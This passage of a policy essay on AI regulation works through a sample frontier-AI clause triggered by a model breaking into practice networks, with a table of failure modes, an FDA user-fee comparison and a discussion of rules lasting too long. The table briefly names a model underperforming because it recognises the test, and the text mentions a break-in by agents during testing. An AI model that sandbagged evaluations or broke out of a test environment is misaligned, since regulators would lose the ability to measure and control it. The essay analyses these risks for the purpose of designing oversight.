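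Permanent staff keep knowledge that would otherwise be lost when governments change. The AI safety institutes, for example, kept specialists through such changes. Permanent staff can also explain to a new minister why a rule exists, though they may defend rules that have outlived their purpose. Permanent posts are also of little use if nobody with technical skills will accept the pay.

### A worked clause for frontier AI

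A clause with a trigger might read as follows. The numbers are only examples.

> If a model breaks into three of the ten practice networks without human help in the regulator's current test, its developer must report this within three days. The regulator's chief tester must confirm or reject the result within ten days. If the tester confirms it, the developer may not release the model until outside inspectors approve its safeguards. The restriction ends after 90 days unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons.

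| Part | What the clause provides | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Three break-ins out of ten | The model does worse because it recognises the test, or the developer tests it half-heartedly |
| Who decides | The chief tester | The government leaves the post empty |
| Deadline | Ten days to confirm or reject | The regulator has too few staff to finish |
| End | 90 days, unless renewed | Renewal becomes routine, or the restriction lapses before the safeguards are ready |

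The clause has a serious gap because it doesn't specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the developer is then allowed to release the model, opponents can defeat the clause by cutting the regulator's budget. If the developer has to wait, it loses money and so has a reason to want a well-staffed regulator.

Drug companies have had this kind of reason for decades. In 1992, they accepted fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers and decide on new drugs faster. The fee law expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time. Critics say the arrangement makes the agency too eager to approve drugs, and an AI regulator funded by fees might face the same pressure. Making developers wait also has a drawback, since a regulator could then block a model by doing nothing.

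The clause also wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because it restricts only release and OpenAI was still testing the agents. A better version would also require secure testing conditions and limit how developers use a model internally after it passes the threshold.

### The risk of locking in a bad rule

Bad rules can last for decades, just as good ones can. Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in place or absent for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. Lasting bad rules are a greater danger for AI because a model's abilities can change within months. Even when a rule is revoked, its details can survive in later legislation. The FRONTIER Act, for example, reused the computing threshold from Biden's revoked order.

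The absence of a rule can persist too. Most of the policies that narrowly failed in the referendums were still not in place a century later. This is a good reason to doubt that a legislature can easily act later, but it doesn't justify a harmful rule, such as one that makes developers spend their safety staff's time on an obsolete test.

A more practical reply is to make some parts of a law last longer than others. A statute could permanently establish the regulator, its right to inspect and the companies' duty to report incidents, while the regulator updated the tests and thresholds. Expiry dates would then make more sense for individual tests than for the whole law. If the regulator hadn't replaced a test by its expiry date, the expired test could stay in use for a few months so that companies wouldn't suddenly face no test.

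This division doesn't protect the law from a government that wants to weaken it, because a new head of the regulator could raise every threshold until no model was covered. Legislators could let the regulator tighten thresholds quickly but require a longer process to loosen them. That would guard against such a government, but it would also keep unnecessarily strict thresholds in place longer.
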